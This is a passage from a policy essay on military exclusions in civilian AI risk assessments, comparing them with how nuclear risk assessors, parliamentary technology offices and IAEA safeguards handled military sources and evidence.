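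If a defence inspectorate published the 150, anyone could add it to the civilian total. If it classified the figure, a minister could add it but a voter could not. In the worst case, nobody has counted. Schwab and colleagues found exclusions like the EU's in many of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, so the question also arises outside Europe. Even a conscientious military lawyer may not produce the missing total because, as Sullivan explains, the laws of war test the expected harm to civilians one strike at a time. If AI supplies many more lawful targets, civilian deaths can multiply although every strike passes the test, and the test does not require anyone to total the deaths.

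Kaplan and Garrick hold that risk is relative to the observer, which is why it matters what readers know. They describe a man in Los Angeles who saw no danger in his mailbox because he did not know somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. Two people can likewise take different risk pictures from the same report if only one has noticed its scope note.

### Whether a label is enough

Defenders of the exclusion can reply that a clearly labelled partial assessment is incomplete but not distorted, just as a road map does not mislead anyone by omitting railways. Schwab and colleagues label their map as one of civilian governance, so a careful reader would not assume that it covers military governance too.

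Risk analysts give this reply some support. Drouin and colleagues write that "lack of completeness is not in and of itself an uncertainty", since it only marks the limits of a model, and they allow operators to narrow a decision to fit the model. Kaplan and Garrick add that every analysis is incomplete, so incompleteness alone is no reason to prefer one option over another. Their point holds only if the omission affects all the options equally. In the invented example, the exclusion lowers the figure for AI but not the figure for the competing hazard.

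The clearest answer to the objection is that the omitted evidence can change the civilian estimate itself. If military incident reports would have raised the estimate of civilian deaths from 100 to 130, then 100 is the wrong number, and labeling it "civilian uses only" does not correct it. Defenders of the exclusion can fairly respond that assessors cannot use secret reports. Lifting the exclusion would not improve the estimate in those cases, although assessors could still say that relevant evidence exists and widen their range. But where armies or investigators have published reports, a rule against considering them makes the civilian estimate less accurate.

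Where the omission affects only the total, the label can work, provided that readers notice it and adjust for it. Experiments suggest that people adjust too little. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes one in which students saw a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that will not start. The full tree had six named causes, such as the battery or the fuel system, and a line for "All Other Problems". Other students saw a shortened tree with three of the named causes and the same last line. Both groups estimated how many of every hundred delays caused by a car not starting each line accounted for.

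Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of delays to other problems. For one of the shortened trees, that share should have risen to 46.8% to cover the three causes the researchers had removed. It only doubled, and the students attributed much of the difference to the three causes still listed. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly as the students. If readers of a civilian AI assessment behave the same way, they will know that something is missing but still underestimate the total risk and attribute too large a share of it to misuse.

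The comparison is imperfect because a scope note at least names military uses, while "All Other Problems" gives no hint of what is missing. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations for the effect and identified biased availability as a broad threat, meaning that people give too little weight to causes that do not come easily to mind. If that explanation is right, a note describing the main military uses should work better than the phrase "non-military domain", which brings few examples to mind. Nobody appears to have tested this with readers of AI assessments.

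Putting a rough military figure in the table would give readers more to work with, but it could also mislead them. Drouin and colleagues warn that analysts often model fires and earthquakes more pessimistically than ordinary equipment failures, so a combined total can mask what drives the risk. A deliberately high guess for military AI could similarly obscure careful civilian estimates. They advise giving decision-makers the result for each source of risk as well as the sum. A panel that followed this advice would print its military estimate on a separate line and explain how rough it is.

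## The case for separate assessments that share evidence

A civilian panel that wants to report a military estimate on a separate line needs a source for it. One option is to keep civilian and military assessments separate, as law and diplomacy favour, and have each side share evidence that bears on the other's estimates. Civilian assessors could then use military data to correct an accident rate without having to judge how militaries fight.

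This position has no standard statement. Its parts come from a defence analyst, peace researchers, nuclear engineers and the record of two parliamentary offices. Some of these people would probably not accept the whole position.

### Why evidence needs to cross the line

Cheverton's *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (2025), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, addresses defence officials who think their exemptions protect them from civilian AI rules. Cheverton calls the boundaries of these exemptions "porous" at best and describes three ways civilian rules can still affect defence. First, armies buy from the same companies as everyone else, so a rule on general-purpose models changes what is on sale even where military use is exempt. Similarly, limits on police surveillance shrink the market for surveillance tools and can raise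 their price for intelligence agencies. Second, the law of armed conflict governs military operations, but judges may apply ordinary liability law to a defence ministry's other activities. Third, some of the cost of compliance and of conflicting technical standards reaches the defence budget.

Cheverton advises armed forces to align their technical standards with civilian ones as far as possible and to adopt civilian tools for risk assessment and safety testing. Her example is aviation, where military and civilian AI systems may have to share airspace. She does not make this argument, but common standards would also help risk assessors, because failure rates from two organisations are much easier to compare if both tested their systems in the same way.

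She wants the defence community to contribute its views to the civilian debate, but she does not ask armies to hand over evidence in return. On its own, her proposal would give armies more influence over civilian rules without giving civilian assessors more data. The AI company PrimerAI sponsored the paper, which is another reason for some caution about her advice.

Peace researchers at SIPRI have studied the opposite direction, from civilian AI to war. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, distinguish deliberate misuse, accidents and slower changes to society. They cite a fake audio clip that circulated just before Slovakia's 2023 election, and camera drones from the Chinese firm DJI, which armies have used on a massive scale in Ukraine despite the company's opposition.

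They conclude that such risks fall "between institutional chairs". The diplomats who negotiated the Global Digital Compact largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military uses were outside their scope, while the talks on autonomous weapons dealt only with military development. National governments have the same problem, because economy ministries usually lead on responsible AI while foreign or defence ministries lead on weapons, and these ministries do not always share what they know.

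### Stating which way the gap points

The easiest proposal to carry out is to add a sentence beside each estimate listing the missing military uses and the direction in which they would probably move the figure. It adapts the nuclear guidance by Drouin and colleagues, who ask for something stricter, an upper limit on whatever the model omits. A panel could write, for example, that military uses would probably raise total deaths by an unknown amount, and that military accident records might move the civilian accident rate in either direction. The panel would have some extra work to do, but it would not need secret information or new powers.

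The proposal fails where nobody knows the direction of the effect of military uses. If a panel has to write "unknown" beside most of its estimates, readers learn little more than they would from a good scope note. The UN panel faces a further difficulty because the General Assembly limited it to non-military AI, so a government could object that estimating the effect of military uses amounts to assessing them.

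### A classified annex

Assessors can also put secret evidence in a second volume for cleared officials and legislators, and publish the rest. In a spending law for 1986, the US Congress ordered a study of this kind on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's programme to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Congress gave the work to its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it had created in 1972 to advise on all kinds of technology, including health, energy and weapons.

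According to the preface to its report *SDI* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) delivered the classified study at the end of August 1987 and then had to agree with the Pentagon on what the public could read. OTA complained that this process moved "very slowly", when it moved at all. Talks progressed only after the Pentagon office that ran SDI stepped in to help, and the public version came out in May 1988. The Pentagon still refused to release the last three chapters, which discussed in general terms how the Soviet Union might counter or attack the system.

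OTA printed the tables of contents of the missing chapters and put their main conclusions in the summary. Readers could therefore learn that Soviet nuclear anti-satellite weapons would threaten all three planned phases of the system, particularly the first two, and that the programme's managers had not seriously studied a world in which both superpowers had such defences in space. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported the threat from Soviet missiles and a warning that the software might fail the first and only time anyone used it. Readers had to trust OTA's conclusions on Soviet attack because they did not get the analysis behind them.

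A national parliament could order a similar annex on military AI. The annex would need cleared staff, and delay would be a serious problem, because after nine months the study might describe models that armies had already replaced. The UN panel could hardly use the method, because it can have no more than two members of the same nationality, and few governments would show military test results to scientists from rival states.

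### Reviewers with security clearance

A smaller version of the same idea is to give a few reviewers access to secret files and let them advise on whether the public estimate should change. The American safety board for defence nuclear sites has such access. OTA tried this with missile defence in 1983, when it hired the physicist Ashton Carter, later US secretary of defence, to study beam weapons in space.

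Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, gives a hostile account of the affair for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He reports that Carter and his OTA manager, Peter Sharfman, had clearances to attend briefings on nuclear weapon designs, which only a handful of congressional committee staff had. OTA could also talk to intelligence analysts, and in a 1984 letter it thanked the CIA for arranging a meeting about anti-satellite weapons. Carter's paper cost only $29,700, whereas a full OTA assessment cost about $500,000 on average and took one to two years.

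*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter 1984) was extremely critical of the programme, and the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw it, citing errors and false conclusions. Critics also accused OTA of publishing secrets. According to Warner, an Army official had read the draft informally and warned that it contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, but OTA published it without asking those offices for clearance. The Pentagon was reluctant to ask for an FBI inquiry because it would have had to say publicly which passages were sensitive. The public therefore had no good way to tell whether the accusation was true.

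OTA and the Pentagon responded by drafting a standard clearance procedure. Informal clearance had exposed OTA to charges of leaking, while the formal negotiations over the 1988 study let the Pentagon remove three chapters. Any ministry that shares secrets with a civilian panel will want similar power to cut material from the panel's report.

Warner also complained that Carter was unsympathetic to missile defence from the start. This was a fair concern, because readers who cannot see the evidence have to judge the reviewer instead. The 1988 study dealt with this better. Its advisory panel included university scientists and executives from the contractors Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, and OTA invited the chief scientist of the SDI programme as an observer. A civilian AI panel could likewise appoint two cleared reviewers with opposing views and publish only what both would sign.

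Congress ended OTA's funding in 1995 under a political pledge to cut the legislature's staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. OTA then had about 200 employees and a budget of $22 million. Its defence work was apparently not the main reason it closed, though earlier quarrels over missile defence may have made it an easier target. Its successor, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency), has produced assessments more slowly. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) counts 16 between 2002 and 2019, roughly what OTA completed in a single year in the early 1980s.

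OTA's record is better evidence for using civilian knowledge in military assessments than for using military findings in civilian ones. For its SDI study, OTA brought in software specialists from Bell Laboratories, the Digital Equipment Corporation and several universities, and their knowledge improved the assessment of a weapon. The study does not include a military finding that corrected an estimate of civilian risk, which is the kind of sharing civilian AI assessments need more.

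### Assessing weapons without secrets

The German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB) has taken a simpler approach. According to the Bundestag (2025), its research committee may commission such studies from a scientific institution outside the parliamentary administration, and since 1990 it has relied on specialists who began as a department of the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre. Their work includes weapons, and in 2011 TAB published a study of military unmanned systems that also considered the systems' economic potential beyond the armed forces.

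TAB's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2020) summarises a longer study. It covers the military and perhaps humanitarian benefits that supporters expect, and critics' doubts about whether delegating life-and-death decisions to machines is ethical, politically responsible and lawful. The Bundestag printed the full study, *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), as an official paper that October. Newspapers covered an expert discussion of it two weeks later, and TAB's list of press coverage runs to June 2024.

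TAB's weapons studies did not lead to its closure, and it was still reporting on its activities in May 2026 (TAB, 2026). This is the best evidence that one civilian office can study both civilian and military technology for decades, at least when it works for a single parliament and does not handle secret files. A public study can help a legislator understand the arguments about autonomous weapons, but it can't include what the armed forces keep secret, such as how often a classified targeting program misidentifies a vehicle.

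### Redacted incident reports

Civilian assessors could learn about failure rates from military incident reports with the sensitive details removed. The idea builds on the G7's voluntary 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. As Boulanin and colleagues summarise it, the code asks developers to work towards sharing information on incidents with industry, governments, civil society and academia. Asking armies to do the same would go beyond the code's text.

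If a language model invented map references during a logistics exercise, the army would delete the unit, place and mission from its report, then share the model's name, the task, the conditions and the kind of error. It would also have to report how often soldiers used the model, because forty errors in a thousand uses is a much higher error rate than forty in a million. This work would need trained staff and a common form, which would be easier to write if military and civilian standards were aligned, as Cheverton advises.

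Secrecy is the obvious obstacle to sharing evidence. Cheverton warns that a public register of commercial models could be a security risk even if it left out every military system, because hostile readers might learn which models those systems rely on. An incident report could be more dangerous, since it also describes how a model fails. An army could delay its reports, or the supplier could combine military and civilian incidents in a single total so that nobody could trace an incident to a user. But a combined total hides the difference between military and civilian conditions, which assessors need to know to decide how much of the military evidence applies to civilians.

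Even armies willing to share incident reports would probably release the least embarrassing ones first. Assessors should therefore use these reports to learn about failures they had not thought of, but not rely on them for failure rates. An inspector with access to all the records could check the selection, but would again need security clearance.

### Joint sessions

To bring the civilian and military sides together, Boulanin and colleagues propose that the UN scientific panel keep AI's effects on international peace and security as a standing item on its agenda. They also suggest that the UN's disarmament office coordinate a joint working group from the treaties on chemical, biological, conventional and nuclear weapons. The working group would address a practical confusion, since the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* finds no clear answer to who would act first if the chemical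 weapons watchdog discovered that an AI model could help someone make such weapons.

The standing item fits the panel's mandate only in part. The fake Slovak recording involved no army, as far as anyone has established, so the panel could study it. The DJI drones are a harder case because they are civilian products put to military use in Ukraine. The panel could presumably assess the software that lets such a drone follow a person, but it could not assess how soldiers use the drone. A joint session would be useful in such cases because another body could assess the military use.

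It is less clear what that other body would be. Resolution 80/58 on military AI created no scientific panel. The closest equivalent is the independent commission that produced GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), a guidance report on military AI that came out of a series of international summits. Bruun and colleagues report that the UN secretary-general has recommended a dedicated process for military AI, and that process might one day provide a permanent partner.

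Joint sessions would cost little, mainly travel and staff time. Boulanin and colleagues point out that such steps can begin without new treaties or a new agency. The larger risk is that governments stay away. The United States rejected even the civilian Global Dialogue, and the group of experts on autonomous weapons works by consensus, so a single state can block its decisions. Meetings between scientists and treaty staff would be harder to veto than meetings between governments. But governments could still refuse to send experts or data, and without those a session on military AI would have little to discuss.

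Some critics fear the opposite, that cooperation will go smoothly and make weapons look respectable. A German paper on theological ethics, published by the FCAS Forum, an advisory circle on the responsible use of technology in a planned European fighter-jet system, describes the problem from the inside. It says that advisers who receive detailed information may influence the design, but that without it their advice stays general and the group risks becoming an "ethics washing machine" with little credibility. Cheverton lists "reputational" benefits among the reasons for armed forces to match civilian safety practice, which gives this worry some support.

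Sharing evidence carries less of this risk than giving approval, provided everyone can see the difference. A civilian panel that uses military accident data to correct a hospital estimate has not endorsed the weapon the data came from. It could say so and refuse to let a ministry cite its name as a sign of safety. It should also publish a list of what it asked for and did not receive. A ministry that wants a good reputation without scrutiny would then gain much less from taking part.

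### Openings in New York and Brussels

Governments can change the UN panel's limits at the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, but they have not promised to do so. In its draft of 4 June 2025, the United Nations (2025) wrote that the panel and the Dialogue "shall be reviewed" there. In a later June draft, it wrote only that the continuation of their terms of reference "may be considered and decided", and the final resolution uses almost the same weaker wording. Read strictly, the clause covers whether to continue the terms, not how to rewrite them. The Assembly can still amend its own resolution if enough governments want to.

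The practical deadline is earlier. CADE expects the panel's first full annual report to inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Under the resolution, the co-chairs of that meeting will hold consultations among governments, and the results will inform the review. A government that wants to link military and civilian assessment would do well to raise it there.

The smallest useful amendment would keep the panel out of military assessment but let it receive military evidence that bears on civilian risks. Opponents of the military resolution might still demand a vote, but they would find it harder to call this an inspection of their armies. The panel could also try to get such evidence without an amendment, since its own resolution already allows it to set up working groups, write thematic briefs and consult outside experts informally. It could ask defence engineers how general-purpose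 models fail in use, then report only what applies to civilians. This may or may not break the non-military limit, depending on how the limit is interpreted, and a cautious panel might wait for the amendment.

The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy counts defence among its flagship sectors and promises a single mechanism for continuous dialogue on AI among the main interested parties. If defence firms and civilian regulators both join, they will have a regular place to compare failures. However, the strategy mainly aims to get organisations to use more AI, and it does not require anyone to share evidence.

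Research funding may give the Commission more influence over evidence sharing. Boulanin and colleagues report that the Commission has proposed allowing dual-use projects in the EU research programme that starts in 2028. The Commission could then make grants conditional on publishing test failures in a form that civilian assessors can use. Developers could decline the money, and military systems developed without EU funds would not be covered.

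## Military exclusions in nuclear risk assessment

Governments have used nuclear technology for both weapons and electricity since the 1950s. One UN committee counted military sources from the start, while American regulators and international inspectors mostly left them out. The EU's Court of Justice later did the same for one treaty. These institutions' records are long enough to provide figures for the four questions.

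### Radiation from weapons tests and from power stations

The UN General Assembly created the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in December 1955 to review the sources of ionising radiation and its effects on people and the environment. UNSCEAR's mandate does not exclude military sources, and its *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2010) assesses fallout from weapons tests alongside radiation from reactors, uranium mines and X-rays. In 2025, by contrast, the General Assembly limited its AI panel to civilian uses.

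The *sievert* measures a dose of radiation by the harm it can do to the body. The average person receives 2.4 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources such as radon gas and cosmic rays. The *collective dose* from a source is the sum of the doses of everyone it reaches, so a thousand people who each receive one millisievert have a collective dose of one person-sievert. Because some radioactive substances last for thousands of years, the committee counts the doses that past releases will cause in future.

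Governments exploded 543 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1980, according to *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), an annex to an UNSCEAR report. *Global levels of radiation exposure* (Gonzalez, 1993) summarised the committee's estimates of the collective dose from these tests and from civilian nuclear power. The estimates are expressed as percentages of the dose from all sources, most of which is natural or medical.

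| Source | Share of collective dose | Equivalent in natural exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric weapons tests | 3.53% | 2.3 years |
| Nuclear power up to 1992 | 0.04% | 10 days |
| Nuclear power, 50 years at the 1992 rate | 0.20% | 50 days |
| Severe accidents up to 1992, including Chernobyl | 0.07% | 20 days |

Nuclear weapons tests account for about 15 times as much dose as civilian nuclear power, even with 50 years of further plant operation included. If the committee had excluded military sources, the total man-made dose in the table, leaving medicine aside, would have been about a twelfth as large. Nuclear power would have made up 77% of that total instead of 6%, and accidents would have made up the rest.

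Including military sources helped the civilian industry's reputation in this case. Gonzalez, then a senior safety official at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used the figures to argue that peaceful nuclear power was "far down the list of concerns". The IAEA exists partly to promote nuclear power, so he had a reason to favor the comparison, but the figures support him.

Von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, estimates that nuclear weapon tests will produce a collective dose of about 30 million person-sieverts. About 26 million of that comes from carbon-14, which has a half-life of 5,700 years, and UNSCEAR expects 90% of the carbon-14 dose to arrive after 2050. If harm rises in proportion to dose even at very low levels, as standard models assume, the carbon-14 will cause between 1.3 and 5.2 million serious illnesses over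 thousands of years. Nobody will be able to detect them among cancers with other causes.

Even if we ignored illnesses so far off, as a sceptic reasonably could, the figure for the tests would still be far larger than the figure for civilian power. The shorter horizon would shrink the civilian figure too, because only about 10% of the dose from the long-lived substances that civilian plants spread around the globe arrives in the first hundred years.

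These figures do not include nuclear war, because UNSCEAR counts only exposures that have happened or will follow from past and present practice. Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk would require including a scenario for nuclear war, and the damage could exceed everything in the table. UNSCEAR therefore leaves out the largest military risk, even though it does not exclude military exposures.

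Secrecy about nuclear tests had little effect on UNSCEAR's estimates of the worldwide dose, because scientists had measured the strontium-90 that fell to the ground. For decades the testing states did not fully disclose how many weapons they had exploded or how powerful they were, and in 1993 the committee raised its count of atmospheric tests from 423 to 520. When governments published the explosive power of their tests, the committee calculated that about 160 megatonnes' worth of fission debris had spread around the globe, almost the same figure that the strontium measurements had given.

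No such check was possible for the people who lived near the test sites, some of whom received very large doses. According to the 2000 annex, the local evidence is too limited for accurate estimates, partly because the testing states paid little attention to local conditions in the early years. Makhijani and Ruff (2024), in a review for a physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, add that much of the relevant data is still secret. Doses at the former sites have since fallen, and Sergei Garmash's news summary of UNSCEAR's newest assessment reports that annual doses at sites in New Mexico, the Marshall Islands and Kazakhstan are now usually well below the natural background.

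### The accidents of 1957 and the reactor study of 1975

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which made nuclear weapons and promoted civilian reactors, published its first study of a major reactor accident. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the worst case was 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Commission polled experts and called the probability "exceedingly low", though it admitted that nobody knew the exact figure.

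Two serious accidents followed that autumn, both at sites that made plutonium for bombs. On 29 September a waste tank exploded at Mayak, a Soviet complex in the Urals, after its cooling failed. The explosion spread radioactive material over about 23,000 square kilometres, where 273,000 people lived. The authorities evacuated the worst-affected area within ten days and took another 18 months to move everyone else who had to leave. Less than two weeks after the explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. Officials quickly banned the sale of local milk, which reduced people's exposure to radioactive iodine. UNSCEAR estimates the collective dose from the fire at 2,000 person-sieverts.

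Routine operation at the weapons plants exposed more people than either accident might suggest. Mayak discharged waste into the Techa River, where villagers drank the water and grazed cattle on the banks, and between 1949 and 1956 they received a collective dose of 6,200 person-sieverts. Discharges from two Siberian plutonium complexes added about 1,400. With the Windscale fire, the total is 9,600 person-sieverts, without counting the Mayak explosion or any American site. Civilian power stations, mines and reprocessing plants exposed people in the surrounding regions to about 8,900 person-sieverts from the start of the industry to the late 1990s, excluding Chernobyl. A few military sites evidently did as much local harm as the whole civilian industry in normal operation.

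The first full estimate of reactor risk, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), did not cover military sites. It examined large water-cooled reactors of the kind then generating electricity in the United States. For 100 such plants, it put the average person's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. It also estimated that fires, dam failures and other non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people.

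Neither 1957 accident would have fit any reasonable definition of the study's subject, because the Windscale reactor was cooled by air and the Mayak explosion happened in a storage tank. The study also left out civilian designs not cooled by water, on the ground that they would play no significant part in American electricity supply that decade. The subtitle on its cover named "U.S. commercial nuclear power plants," which disclosed the limits of its scope much more clearly than the UN's AI panel did.

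A third military accident involved one of the two reactor types that the study later covered. In January 1961 an accident at SL-1, a small army boiling-water reactor in Idaho, killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod too far out. The study noted that commercial reactors of the two types had run for some 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. This was true, but the commercial record left out SL-1, which had melted part of its core. The army reactor was tiny by commercial standards and its operators moved the rods by hand, so its accident rate would have been a poor guide to a large power station's. Still, the accident led designers to adopt the rule that a reactor must stay shut down even if its most important control rod is stuck outside the core.

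According to Wellock, critics fiercely attacked the study for unsound comparisons between risks, incomplete data, faulty calculations and too little outside review, but not for leaving out military reactors. An independent group examined these complaints, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted its findings, according to the *TMI-2 Reports Summary*, and partly rejected the study in 1979. The study's reputation recovered after the Three Mile Island accident that year, when engineers recognised weaknesses it had identified. The military exclusion seems to have done little damage to the study's stated purpose, but it would have misled anyone who took the study as an estimate of the risks of nuclear technology in general.

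Military methods had already reached civilian engineers. Bell Labs created fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme, and engineers used them on the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, before the Reactor Safety Study applied them to power stations. The Reactor Safety Study credited the Defense Department and NASA with many of its techniques. An exclusion can keep military accident reports out of civilian assessments without keeping out military methods, which are much easier to declassify.

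### Weapons plants that regulated themselves

After Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed commercial reactors. The weapons plants went to a separate agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. With few exceptions, the department wrote the safety rules for these plants and checked its own compliance. The civilian regulator had no authority over them, so American law had a military exclusion much like the one in the EU's AI Act.

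Early operators released far more radioactive material than their successors would tolerate. The 2000 annex attributes this to pressure to meet production schedules and weak controls on waste, and cites an estimate of some 5,000 contaminated locations in the United States, some unrelated to weapons. Few people measured the releases at the time, so scientists have had to reconstruct the doses decades later.

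Public pressure grew in the late 1980s. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, a civilian plant in another country, prompted scrutiny of the weapons plants that their own record had not. The Energy Department asked outside experts to examine its reactors, including Hanford's N Reactor, which used graphite like the Chernobyl reactor and produced both plutonium and electricity. The experts recommended independent oversight. The department closed the N Reactor for repairs in 1987 and never restarted it. IPPNW, the international physicians' group for which Makhijani and Ruff later wrote, recalls that news reports about the weapons complex led it to set up a commission on the subject in December 1988 (IPPNW 1991).

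Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988. It has five members, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They can enter defence nuclear sites, read the Energy Department's records, hold hearings and summon witnesses. They review designs for new plants and investigate accidents. When they send the Secretary of Energy a formal recommendation, the Secretary must publicly accept or reject it and explain any rejection. They also send it to the President if they see an imminent or severe threat to the public.

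The board can only make recommendations, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can write binding rules for commercial operators, fine them and shut their plants. Congress also excluded the naval reactor programme, the transport of nuclear explosives and the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's remit, although its members may see weapons information that they need for other work. The board's access to information has also caused disputes. In 2018 an Energy Department order restricted how staff and contractors dealt with the board, and Congress responded by strengthening the board's right to information in the defence act for 2020.

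The cost of the earlier period is still growing. The Energy Department recently reported more than $500 billion in environmental liabilities, most of it for cleaning up after weapons production. At Hanford alone, 177 underground tanks hold about 56 million US gallons of radioactive waste. No estimate of commercial reactor risks would have included these costs, because commercial reactors did not cause them.

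Self-regulation accounts for only part of the cleanup bill. Civilian practice was also poor in the early decades. UNSCEAR notes that many abandoned uranium mining sites have not been cleaned up and that operators sometimes dumped waste at sea. Weapons plants also produced far more liquid waste than power stations because they dissolved their fuel to extract plutonium. Still, an inspector with the power to refuse a licence would probably have objected to single-walled waste tanks long before 1988. The board's first three decades support the more limited conclusion that outsiders with security clearance can examine weapons plants without giving away weapons secrets, which some officials had doubted.

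### What inspectors could see in Iraq

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept *safeguards*, which are IAEA checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The treaty requires these checks on material in "all peaceful nuclear activities". In the early decades, inspectors mostly confirmed that declared material was still where the government had said it was. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept only voluntary checks, which leave out their weapons programmes.

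Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared its research reactors at Tuwaitha, south-east of Baghdad. Inspectors visited about twice a year and accounted for the fuel. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers in Iraq, and its teams found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine reason to enter.

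The earlier reports were accurate about the declared fuel, but readers were wrong to treat them as evidence of Iraq's intentions. Inspectors missed the weapons programme because Iraq had hidden it and they had seldom used their right to check that a state had declared all its material. This was not a military exclusion in the usual sense, because the agency's agreements already gave inspectors that right and a secret weapons programme breached the treaty.

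The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997 to widen the agency's checks on states' nuclear activities. The protocol is a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. It requires governments to also report on uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors may visit other buildings at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared enrichment. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force. States that have refused remain under the older, narrower checks, though they may be the states where wider checks matter most.

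### The clause for naval reactors

The safeguards agreements themselves also contain a gap. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosives but not submarine reactors, so paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, published in 1972, lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty allows.

The state must first tell the agency what it plans and show that it has not promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make weapons with it while safeguards are suspended. The two sides then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will be suspended, and the state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. Safeguards resume once the material returns to peaceful use. Under the clause, the agency's consent covers only timing, procedures and reporting, and "shall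 not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

Outside analysts estimate that an American-style submarine reactor contains several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb. The reactor in a Virginia-class submarine is designed to run for about 33 years without refuelling, so inspectors might be unable to see the uranium for that long.

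No state had used the clause when Australia and Brazil began talks with the agency about fuel for their nuclear-powered submarines. Australia plans to buy and build its submarines under the AUKUS pact with Britain and the United States, and Brazil is building one. Supporters argue that the complete, sealed reactors Australia intends to receive would be very hard to open secretly. Critics worry less about Australia than about a later government that might cite the clause with worse intentions. Both can be right, because an exclusion that is safe for a trusted user may still leave the assessor unable to tell that user from an untrustworthy one.

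### A British training reactor in the EU's court

Article 37 of the Euratom Treaty, the 1957 agreement on nuclear energy in Europe, requires member states to give the European Commission data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste, so that the Commission can judge whether the waste might contaminate another member state. When Britain decided to dismantle Jason, a small reactor that the navy had used for training at Greenwich in London, it did not supply the data, and the Commission took Britain to court.

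The European Commission argued that the Euratom Treaty's health rules applied to military installations because the treaty contained no general exception for them. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in case C-61/03, decided on 12 April 2005. It reasoned that a treaty meant to cover military activities would have included rules to protect states' essential defence interests. Because the treaty had no such rules, the Court held that it did not apply to military uses of nuclear energy. A year later, in case C-65/04, the Court applied the same reasoning to the repair of a British nuclear submarine in Gibraltar.

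A small training reactor in a capital city gives off the same kinds of waste as a university's reactor of the same design, so the physical risk to neighbours did not depend on whether the military ran it. The judges acknowledged that military uses could endanger health and the environment, and suggested that the Community might act under its other treaty. In the meantime, the exclusion left other governments with no right under Article 37 to a forecast of the waste's effects, which would have been easy to make, although Britain could still offer one.

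### Bomb survivors and civilian dose limits

Supporters of the exclusion can point out that the most important numbers in radiation protection rest largely on military evidence. In a 1994 report, UNSCEAR described studies of exposed groups as the main basis for estimating cancer risk from radiation. The best known group is the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whom American and Japanese researchers have followed since the late 1940s. Patients, nuclear workers and residents of contaminated areas provide further evidence. The United Nations still describes UNSCEAR's evaluations as the scientific basis for international limits that protect the public, workers and patients.

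Researchers use each atomic bomb survivor's position at the time of the explosion to estimate the radiation dose he or she received. They then compare cancer rates at different doses, calculate the extra risk per sievert and apply it to people such as power station workers. Gonzalez cites UNSCEAR's finding that radiation from the bombs caused only about 350 of the 3,350 cancer deaths among heavily exposed survivors.

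New military information has also changed civilian rules. In the 1980s scientists from American weapons laboratories recalculated the radiation emitted by the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, and a joint American and Japanese group used the results to revise estimates of the survivors' doses in 1986. The new estimates, together with more years of cancer records, raised the estimated risk per sievert. In 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most governments follow, cut its recommended limit for workers from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20.

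UNSCEAR's use of data from atomic bomb survivors is a strong counter-example to the idea that civilian assessments inevitably lose military evidence, but it is weak support for excluding military uses. UNSCEAR could use the data because its founders had not excluded military evidence, and because the people harmed were civilians whom doctors could examine without access to a weapon. The data also needed adjusting, since the survivors received their dose in an instant while workers receive theirs over decades, and scientists still disagree about how to convert one into the other.

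### The American nuclear navy

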